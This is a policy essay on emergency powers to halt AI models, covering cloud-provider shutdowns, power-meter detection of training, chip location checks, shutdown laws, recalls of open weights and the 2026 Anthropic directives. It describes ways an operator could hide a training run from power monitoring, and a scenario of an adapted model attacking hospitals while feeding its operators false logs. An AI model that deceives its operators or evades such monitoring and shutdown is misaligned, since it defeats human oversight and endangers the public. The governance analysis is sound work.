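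In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but in April 2026 the company certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models it trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and that it is unknown whether versions of them survive elsewhere.

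## The case for acting on compute clusters and cloud providers

Of the things an AI emergency order could act on, a compute cluster is the most like a mine or a factory. The 15,000 chips that train Heron need a data centre, although its weights fit on a portable drive. A cluster has an address, an owner, a power supply and doors an inspector can enter, and its operator can stop the work inside without the developer's help.

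*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the general case for governing AI through its hardware. Large clusters are easy to detect because they contain thousands of specialised chips and use a great deal of electricity. Their owners can deny people access, which is much harder with data or a trained model. Computing power is also measurable, and a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips. In an emergency, the ability to deny access is probably the most useful of these properties, because a developer that loses access to a cluster has no copy of it to use instead.

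*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examined how well the companies that rent out this computing could verify customers' identities, classify their work, measure how much computing they use and keep records. If a developer refuses to act or cannot, an official could send the order to a provider with those abilities instead. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. A firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The model starts breaking into hospitals and utilities and feeding the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, and the firm sees nothing wrong, but the data centre's operator could still switch off the machines.

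### How a provider would stop a run

Suppose an official orders Heron's cloud provider to halt the training run at once. The provider would have four main jobs.

1. **Find the customer.** At $2 an hour for each chip, Heron's run is worth about $84 million, so the provider should know the account well. The search takes longer if the developer rents through a subsidiary or a reseller, or has spread the work over several accounts.

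2. **Isolate the storage.** The provider blocks transfers out of the drives that hold Heron's checkpoints and suspends the developer's keys to them. It should do this before it touches the run, because a sudden stop would alert the developer, who could copy a checkpoint elsewhere within minutes.

3. **Suspend the job.** Many clusters have a scheduler, a program that assigns work to machines. If the provider runs the scheduler, it can end the job directly. Some large customers rent bare machines and use their own scheduler, in which case the provider has to disconnect the machines from each other or turn them off. It needs to do this to all of them, since the developer's software may otherwise drop the missing machines and restart on the rest.

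4. **Keep the logs.** The provider copies its records of jobs, sign-ins, network traffic and chip use to a place the customer cannot alter. Investigators will need them to work out what was running and whether anyone moved a checkpoint.

The provider can do most of this quickly, but it may not be able to single out Heron. If the developer has three projects on those machines, the provider can easily suspend all three but would need the developer's help to suspend only one. An order to the provider is therefore best for the first few hours. Once the developer identifies Heron's processes, the official can narrow the order and let the other work resume.

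### Checking that training has stopped

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates unplugging a data centre from its main and backup power as highly feasible, and possible within a year. Outsiders could check that the site was unplugged from its power use, their knowledge of its generators and perhaps thermal images.

If an order stops training but lets the same site keep running models for customers (inference), the chips will be busy whether or not the operator complies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether they could distinguish training from inference using a meter on the building's power supply. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls regularly. Inference should not show this pattern, because requests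 arrive and finish at different times. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

The method also raised a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods without a large training run. A day has 288 such periods, so a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the readings into a running test, which raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

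They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The most successful was varying sharply how much work the chips did in each step. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the running test still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. The test would have missed nearly all the others however long the meter ran. In a small training experiment, an operator hiding a run needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. If that held for a model of Heron's size, the last 40 percent of its run would take about 89 days instead of 46.

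These results come from simulated power readings, since companies keep measurements of whole data centres private. At a real site, some legitimate work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may draw power in a pattern similar to that of training. A battery between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the pattern that training produces, although an inspector could place a second meter between the battery and the chips.

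Measurements from a real chip support the idea that power draw can show whether a chip is training an AI model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. They distinguished training from everything else with 97 percent accuracy, on models not used to train the detector. But their probe took ten million readings a second from one chip, and an inspector is unlikely to have such close access across a whole cluster.

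Identifying the kind of work a cluster is running is a separate problem from measuring how much it is running. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing a dishonest operator could hide. The 2024 argument that outsiders can easily measure and verify computing power therefore looks too optimistic when the operator is trying to cheat.

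Network traffic also gives clues about what a cluster is doing. Chips that are training one model exchange large amounts of data at every step, whereas copies of a finished model can mostly answer requests separately. Traffic leaving the building can show that someone has sent out a file as large as a checkpoint. But encryption hides what the file is, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that taps on the links between chips rely on hardware the operator controls.

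Logs are the only one of these sources that can identify Heron by name, but the operator writes them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a registry in which data centres record each run's checkpoints, data and settings in enough detail for someone to repeat it. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the run from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next. The registry would not reveal a run the operator left out, so the inspector should also compare the registry with the power readings. A log that lists 15,000 chips as idle is false if the meter shows them drawing full power.

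### Location checks and limits built into chips

Inspectors can only visit clusters the government knows about. One proposal is for chips to prove roughly where they are by answering a coded challenge from a trusted server, which times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several servers narrow down the location, and how a chip could restrict its own operation in a forbidden area.

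The software version of this check is nearly ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that the system would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Versions with strong protection against tampering still need research. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip and that Nvidia is developing its own system. It also reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips, so it would not show officials where clusters are inside the United States.

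Other proposals would build a limit into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a cap on the speed at which chips exchange data, which would stop a buyer from joining them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. It also describes multiparty control, in which several parties must approve a frontier training run with digital signatures before it can start. If the chips needed a new signature every day, an official could end a run by withholding one.

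These limits would do little if an emergency came soon, because the chips already in data centres were built without them. A manufacturer could add a location check to existing chips through a software update, but stronger controls need new hardware. The limits also create a new danger, since someone who stole or blocked the signatures might be able to stop legitimate work in many data centres.

### Stopping the next model but not the last one

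The strongest argument for acting on clusters applies to training, which takes far more hardware than running the finished model. One server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Heron's 1,000 gigabytes of weights and leave 536 for handling requests. The table uses 1.1 kilowatts per chip, in line with the illustrative figures in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, and leaves out cooling.

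| | Training Heron | Running one copy of Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,000 | 8 |
| Servers with eight chips each | 1,875 | 1 |
| Power for the chips | 16.5 megawatts | 8.8 kilowatts |
| Time needed on a single server | About 600 years | It can start answering once the weights have loaded |

Some frontier training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips, while one server uses about as much power as a few electric ovens and would fit in an ordinary office building with suitable wiring and cooling. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have trained it.

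Suppose an official orders every cluster of more than 5,000 chips to stop. This would halt any training run on Heron's scale, including work on Heron's successor. A single copy of Heron on a rented server would keep running, and an inspector watching for 16-megawatt loads would not notice it. Lowering the limit to eight chips would catch that server, but would also cover very many universities, hospitals and small companies.

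An order on large clusters would still reduce how much Heron could do. The 15,000 chips could hold 1,875 copies at once, so closing the cluster matters much more if the danger comes from thousands of agents working together than if one copy is enough to help someone design a pathogen. Even a deployed system under one company's control can be awkward to stop by switching off hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful systems run across many computers, with no single off switch. OpenAI is therefore working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would stop agents and the resources they depend on.

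### Laws that would bind the operator

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put a shutdown duty on operators of computing clusters. It would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model the bill covered. The operator would have had to identify the customer and its source of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, log the internet address and time of each access, and keep records of its own compliance for seven years. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control", which would have covered inference as well as training.

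The bill required operators to have this ability but did not give any official an emergency power to make them use it. The Attorney General could sue and ask a court for an injunction. The fine for an operator's first violation was at most $50,000, less than two hours' rent for Heron's chips, and fines for related violations could not exceed $10 million in total.

SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster also required a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. If chips achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed in practice, each chip in the Heron example has a maximum of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a cluster would need 40,000 of them to reach the threshold. Heron's 15,000 chips would have counted only as part of a larger cluster.

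The main American bills of 2026 contain no similar duty. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model to others, although the U.S. House draft would direct the Secretary to consider requiring those companies to be able to throttle a model's "compute allocation". The FRONTIER Act could punish a cloud provider that knowingly kept a forbidden run going, but would not require it to prepare a way to stop one.

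UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group, goes further. It would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. Data centres used for AI would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. If an operator did not comply, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

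The amendment's definition of an emergency would exclude some of the cases where the power would be most useful. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important networks, and that the failure poses a catastrophic risk. The system must also be available to many people in Britain or to essential services. If a model still in training broke into a hospital's network, the power might not apply, even though the duties to install equipment and hold drills cover data centres used for training.

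The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early June 2026. In February, the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick had moved a narrower change that would let ministers order the removal or disabling of hardware for national security (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a shutdown power in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again.

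### Shared buildings, scattered runs and foreign clusters

A data centre may serve many customers who have nothing to do with the danger. If Heron uses 15,000 of a building's 60,000 chips, closing the building also stops 45,000 chips that other customers are renting for about $2.2 million a day. Some of those customers may be running hospital records or payment systems. The official can avoid most of this harm by naming Heron's machines in the order instead of the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres, which would make even a full shutdown less harmful.

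A developer could also split a run between sites. Suppose Heron's developer uses five data centres with 3,000 chips each. The sites have to combine their changes to the trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, each exchange involves two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. Training would be far too slow if the sites did this after every one-second step, but each site can work alone for 500 steps before they combine results. The exchange then adds about a third to the training time, if the method works as well as ordinary training.

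Splitting the run makes it easier to miss. A rule that applies only to very large clusters might cover none of the five sites, and each provider would see a customer of moderate size. But 3,000 chips still draw more than three megawatts, and the chips within each site would probably still work in step, so a power meter might detect the run. Counting a customer's computing across all sites and providers would be a better response, though it requires providers to verify who their customers are and share that information with the government. An emergency order could then go to all five sites at once.

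Clusters abroad are harder to control. The United States can order an American company to stop a job in a data centre it runs in another country, but has much less power over a foreign provider with no American business. A location check could reveal that an exported chip is in the wrong place without stopping the chip from running. A worldwide halt would need orders from several governments, as the grounding of the 737 MAX did. Britain may also want power over companies abroad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a government clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies wherever they are and test their systems.

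Addressing an order to the provider as well as the developer also helps little when they are the same company. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres. If such a company refused an order, no independent provider could suspend the training job. The official would need inspectors with a legal right to enter and a power meter that the company could not alter.

Cutting a data centre's electricity from outside is a weak substitute. Colgan and colleagues put it last in a sequence of six responses, after measures such as disconnecting the network and having the operator shut down the site. They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough, and that backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. They expect that if companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, which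 takes time. They also think that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The British amendment's equipment and drills would at least begin to address that problem.

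## Whether an order reaches copies held by others

Switching off one data centre does not stop a copy of Heron that another company runs elsewhere. People who want an emergency power over AI disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, so a government must act before release or not at all. Others argue that an order that reaches only some copies still prevents harm, as a product recall does when the company recovers only some of the products.

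The answer depends partly on who has the copies. The table assumes that Heron's developer is willing to cooperate.

| Holder | Whom an official can order | What the developer can still do | What is left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company hosting Heron under contract | The cloud company | End the contract and ask the company to stop | Nothing, if the company obeys |
| A deployer with its own copy | The deployer, once the developer supplies a list of licensees | Withdraw the licence, and sue if the deployer carries on | The deployer's product, until it complies |
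| A member of the public who downloaded open weights | Websites that offer the file and companies that run it for others, but rarely the person | Take down its own download page | Every private copy |
| A firm abroad | The firm's local offices, app shops and internet providers; only its own government can easily order the firm | Withdraw the licence and any support | The service at home, and for anyone who gets round a block |
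| A thief | Nobody, until investigators know who or where the thief is | Change passwords and help other companies recognise the file | The stolen copy |

### Licensed copies on other people's machines

A developer that licenses its weights to a cloud company, a bank or a ministry may give up the ability to switch the model off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one example, Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also cannot see users' requests or the risk scores that a safeguard gives them. It cannot send out a patch, so it has to train a replacement model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

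Pentagon officials had feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, and the judge found no evidence that it could. That finding helped the company in court, but it also means that an emergency order telling Anthropic to stop inference on Claude Gov would achieve nothing. The order would have to go to whoever runs the servers.

The 2026 bills cover these holders unevenly. A cloud company that knowingly kept serving Heron's customers on the developer's behalf would probably break an order under the FRONTIER Act. A bank that runs its own copy for its own staff is a harder case, because its work may not count as the developer's development, deployment or internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the bank, because the bank doesn't sell access to anyone.

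An order written for deployers might read:

> Any organisation that holds Heron's weights under licence must stop running them by 6 p.m. tomorrow. It must disconnect the files from every network and tell us by noon on Friday how many copies it has and where they are. For up to 14 days, a hospital may keep Heron in a service that patients depend on, if a member of staff approves each action Heron takes.

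The official could send the order to licensees only after getting a list of them from the developer, much as a food regulator relies on a manufacturer's delivery records. The exception for hospitals deliberately leaves some copies of Heron running. That would be reasonable if the danger was that Heron acted unpredictably, since staff could catch mistakes, but not if intruders could use the hospital's copy to attack other networks.

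### The Pentagon's order to Anthropic's customers

The closest American precedent for an order on deployers arose from a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to let it be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

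A designation of this kind takes effect through the buyer. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), one of the two laws lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and bar its contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. Anthropic did not have to close an endpoint or delete a file, and its private customers could continue as before.

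Many agencies acted within days. The government's purchasing agency suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform on the day of the President's post, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. But the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. The timing seems to have depended on how each customer used the model. An office can stop using an online service in an afternoon, but a department that has built a model into its own software needs a replacement.

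Hegseth had announced a ban on all business with Anthropic, but the order turned out to ban supplying Claude only under certain contracts. According to *ICYMI*, a note from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers conceded in the California case that contractors could still use Claude commercially and for other agencies. They also conceded that, under the law at issue in that case, contractors could use a general licence for Claude to write software for a national security system.

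On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no power to make contractors boycott the company. On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

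The law the D.C. Circuit applied has the main features of an emergency power. The agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency can postpone both if the need is urgent.

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the majority's broad reading of the law. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the law for people who sabotage systems by deception. On the majority's reading, a developer that built a remote off switch into its customers' copies to satisfy a safety law might strengthen the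 case for excluding that developer from defence work. Congress could avoid that by exempting shutdowns that the government orders.

The case is a model for orders on customers, but it also shows their danger. An official can badly hurt a company through its customers, and most customers have little reason to fight the order on the company's behalf, since they can buy from someone else.

### How far open weights have spread

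Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no list of licensees to hand over. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly on the hosting site Hugging Face. They put cumulative downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942.1 million and Meta's Llama models for 476 million.

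Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, not the number of people who have a copy. A testing program that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year and may leave no lasting copy, while a company that downloads a model once and puts it on 500 servers adds one. Their total excludes downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope.

The total is also a poor guide to the most dangerous models, because about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. At one byte per weight, such a model takes up less than 10 gigabytes and can run on a good home computer. The largest open models need much more hardware. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, and that developers ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on a blind coding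 leaderboard. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, so it would take two of the eight-chip servers that could each run Heron. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it would fit on one.

Few individuals own a server like that, so most people who want to use a very large open model will go through a company that runs it for them. An official can find that company. But those who could run the model privately include well-funded criminals and hostile governments.

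Derivatives are harder to count than downloads. Lambert and Brand give shares instead of totals. In February 2026, 69 percent of new derivatives came from Qwen and 11 percent from Llama. They rely on a tag in which the person uploading a model names its parent, and they leave out models with five or fewer downloads. A website could use the same tag to find Heron's derivatives on the day of an order, but anyone trying to evade the order would leave the tag blank. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives a fuller picture by combining Hugging Face's entire download history with a hand-checked tree of which models came from which. It notes that Hugging Face's internal records are more precise than the public figures, so an official should ask for them early.

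Removing a popular model would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers and found that, among those from 2026 that used a single model family, 44 percent used an open-weight one, and half of these used Qwen. The removal would affect researchers who depend on a hosting company, though those with a local copy could in practice ignore it.

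In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model, WizardLM-2, and withdrew it about a day later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon put them back online. But Microsoft was not trying to suppress every copy, and nobody had ordered Hugging Face to remove the new uploads, so this was only a small test of what happens when a model is withdrawn.

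### Orders against files that people have already copied

The United States tried something similar with gun designs in 2013. In early May, a group called Defense Distributed, led by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable handgun. On 8 May the State Department told the group to take them down, along with nine other designs for firearm parts. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that the department relied on arms export law, on the theory that posting the files amounted to sharing controlled technical data. The department had not yet decided whether the law covered the files, but its letter, quoted by The Daily Dot, said the data should be "removed from public access immediately" in the meantime.

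Wilson complied, but he told Forbes that removing the files from public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine. People had downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Many had used Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand, and the file-sharing site Pirate Bay also had copies, according to Popular Science (2013). Wilson concluded, "we win". The ABA Journal noted that the matter was beyond American authorities' control because copies had been posted abroad.

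The addressee complied fully with the order, but the order didn't recover the copies already downloaded. It is less clear whether it reduced the number of people who ended up with the design. The 100,000 downloads came before the letter, so they don't show how many people later looked for the files on Wilson's site, found nothing and gave up. Some of the downloads may also have been by journalists and curious people who were never going to print a gun.

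The comparison with the Liberator gun design overstates how easily Heron could spread. The design is a small file that anyone could email to a friend, whereas Heron takes up a terabyte and needs a server. But the comparison understates how much one person could do with a copy. Someone with the design has to print every gun, while someone with Heron's weights could run hundreds of copies at once, given enough chips.

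American sanctions law raised a different question, whether software that nobody controls can be a lawful target. Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. The Treasury Department banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, and Morgan Lewis (2024) notes that the ban also named certain wallet addresses and the service's web address. Six users challenged the ban in court.

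In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit sided with the users. It held that smart contracts that nobody can change are not "property" under the sanctions laws (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). According to the law firm BCLP, the court reasoned that the developers had permanently removed anyone's ability to control the code, so nobody could exclude others from using it. BCLP adds that the ruling would probably not protect a network whose operators had kept some control.

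Published weights resemble those contracts in that no one, including the developer, can stop the world from using Heron after its release. But each copy is on a drive whose owner can delete the file or refuse to share it. A court could treat "Heron, wherever it may be" as something nobody owns and still treat the copy on a company's server as that company's property. The decision also interprets existing sanctions laws, so it does not prevent Congress from writing a new one that names model weights, though the copies would still be as hard to find.

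### Firms abroad and national blocks

The European Union has had the power to recall AI models since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers over the most advanced models took effect. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission.

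The conditions for a recall are oddly looser than those for measures to reduce a risk. Before asking for such measures, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, while a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission is still likely to be cautious, since it describes technical talks with companies as its first choice and says it may use its formal powers when those fail. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise lists withdrawal and recall as steps for serious cases. Article 93 does not require talks first, so the Commission could move quickly if it had to, but the article does not design the power for use within hours.

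It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI *system* as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. The Act has no matching definition for a model. If the same wording applies, the provider of an open-weight model could satisfy a request by taking down its files and asking users to delete their copies, because a measure only has to aim at a recall, not achieve one. The request would bind the provider but not, for example, a student in Lyon who already had the weights.

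Most of the companies the Commission would have to deal with are American or Chinese. The Commission can fine a foreign company that sells in Europe. If a company has no European business, the Commission has to act on intermediaries, such as app stores, hosting sites and internet providers.

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order, with immediate effect, telling the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, as Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* announced. The companies had removed the app from Italian app stores and told the authority that they had not entered the Italian market and that European law did not apply to them. The order itself, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records that when officials checked that day, the app was gone but the website still worked. According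 to datenschutz notizen, the authority thought European law applied because people in Italy were using DeepSeek.

The order applied to the handling of personal data, so it could not have covered DeepSeek's published weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists DeepSeek R1 among the models that anyone can download and run. The day after the order, an Italian company could have run R1 on its own server without sending any data to China, which would have addressed much of the authority's concern. If the concern had been that R1 could help someone write malicious software, the order would have cut off the chatbot but left the downloadable weights, which are more useful to criminals, available.

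Some countries block a service through internet providers. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexual images of real people. Providers generally block a service by refusing to look up its address or by dropping traffic sent to it. They can act within hours and need no help from the company. But users can get round the block with a virtual private network, which sends their traffic through another country. Grok is also built into the social network X, so a government that wants to block Grok completely has to decide whether to block X too.

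A block would deter casual users of Heron much more than determined ones. It would help somewhat if the harm comes from large numbers of people, as it did with the images, but it would do little to stop someone who wants a single dangerous answer and can spend five minutes setting up a private network.

Open weights published abroad reach most American users through American companies. The United States cannot easily order Alibaba to take down a Qwen model, but Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey a lawful order to stop offering it. The file would still be on ModelScope, and the order would also cut off researchers in countries whose governments saw no danger, unless it applied only to downloads from American addresses.

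### Stolen copies

A thief already breaks the law by holding Heron's weights, so an order against the thief adds little. Orders to the companies a thief might need are more useful. A thief without an eight-chip server has to rent one, so officials could tell cloud companies to check new customers who rent that kind of machine and to look for Heron's file, using a hash to catch exact copies. They could also tell hosting sites to reject uploads of the file. These orders would not affect a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

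The developer can change its passwords, close the route the thief used and hand its access logs to investigators. It should also tell the government what the stolen model can do, because potential victims of an attack may need to prepare.

In such a case, the developer's own service may be worth keeping open. Suppose the thief uses Heron to find weaknesses in hospital networks. The hospitals' security staff could use Heron to find the same weaknesses first, but an order that closed the service would take the model away from them and not from the thief. The same applies to an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded. An official should ask who would still have the model after the order, as well as how many copies it would stop. Restricting the service to known defenders would probably be better than closing it.

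### Whether a partial recall is worth having

The case for acting only before release assumes that one copy is enough to cause a disaster. If so, recovering 65 percent of the copies may not prevent any harm, even though recovering 65 percent of faulty heaters would.

Whether that follows depends on how many of the holders are dangerous. Let *n* be the number of people with a copy, and *p* the chance that any one of them uses it to cause a disaster. If they act independently:

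> chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 10,000 people have Heron, and 6,500 of them delete it because of an order. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a disaster falls only from about 99.995 percent to 97 percent. If *p* is one in a million, it falls from about 1 percent to 0.35 percent, almost the same 65 percent cut as with the heaters. A partial recall can therefore be worthwhile even when one copy is enough for a disaster, as long as very few holders would cause one.

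The calculation overstates how much the recall would reduce the danger, because it assumes that the people who delete their copies are as dangerous as those who don't. Law-abiding holders will comply first. If ten of the 10,000 holders are criminals and none of them obeys, the order does not reduce the main danger, though it would still reduce the number of places from which someone else could steal the file. Orders to hosting sites and cloud companies avoid much of this problem, since a criminal who depends on a rented server loses access whether or not he wants to comply.

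Acting before release is also difficult, because an official has to predict what people will do with a model that nobody outside the developer has used, and the worst problems may appear only afterwards. A block also stops being useful once someone else publishes a similar model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead in 2025, DeepSeek brought its open-weight R1 close to the best closed models again. If rivals catch up in a few months, stopping one developer from publishing delays public access to a similar model by only those few months, unless the power also covers the rivals.

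Where one determined person could cause the harm, the power to stop a release is worth more than any power to recall copies afterwards. An order that reaches only some copies is easier to justify where harm grows with the number of users or the amount of computing, as with fraud, sexual images or mass hacking. Most open questions concern cases between these two, and a few kinds of evidence would help to settle them.

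The most useful evidence would be records of real misuse that show whether people ran their own copy or went through a company. If nine in ten attacks with open-weight models used rented services, orders to those services could stop most of them, at least until the attackers moved elsewhere. If most attackers already had their own machines, the orders would mainly inconvenience the services' other users. Cloud companies and police forces could collect this information now.

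Governments could also run a drill. A developer would publish a harmless but popular model, and after a month officials would ask the main hosting sites to remove it and its derivatives. One day, one week and three months later, researchers would count new downloads, new uploads under other names and the companies still running the model. Fewer people would be determined to keep a harmless model than a forbidden one, so the result would be a best case. If downloads recovered within a week even then, a plan that relied on recalling a dangerous model after its release would be hard to defend.

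## Whether an order can be narrow and still be obeyed: the June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The second main disagreement about emergency orders is how precisely an official can aim them. A narrow order spares people who have done nothing wrong, but only if the recipient can tell who or what it covers. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic is the fullest test so far. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two AI models, and Anthropic shut both models to everyone, including Americans.

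### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor, partly because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, which first came out in April. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

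Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets round the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June. Accounts of the next day differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

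In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals access to either model, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
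|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | The letter arrived, and Anthropic shut both models by about 10 p.m. | None | None |
| 26 June | A second letter exempted named organisations | None | The named organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement | None yet | The named organisations |
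| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring general access | The public | Selected partners, with wider access under discussion |

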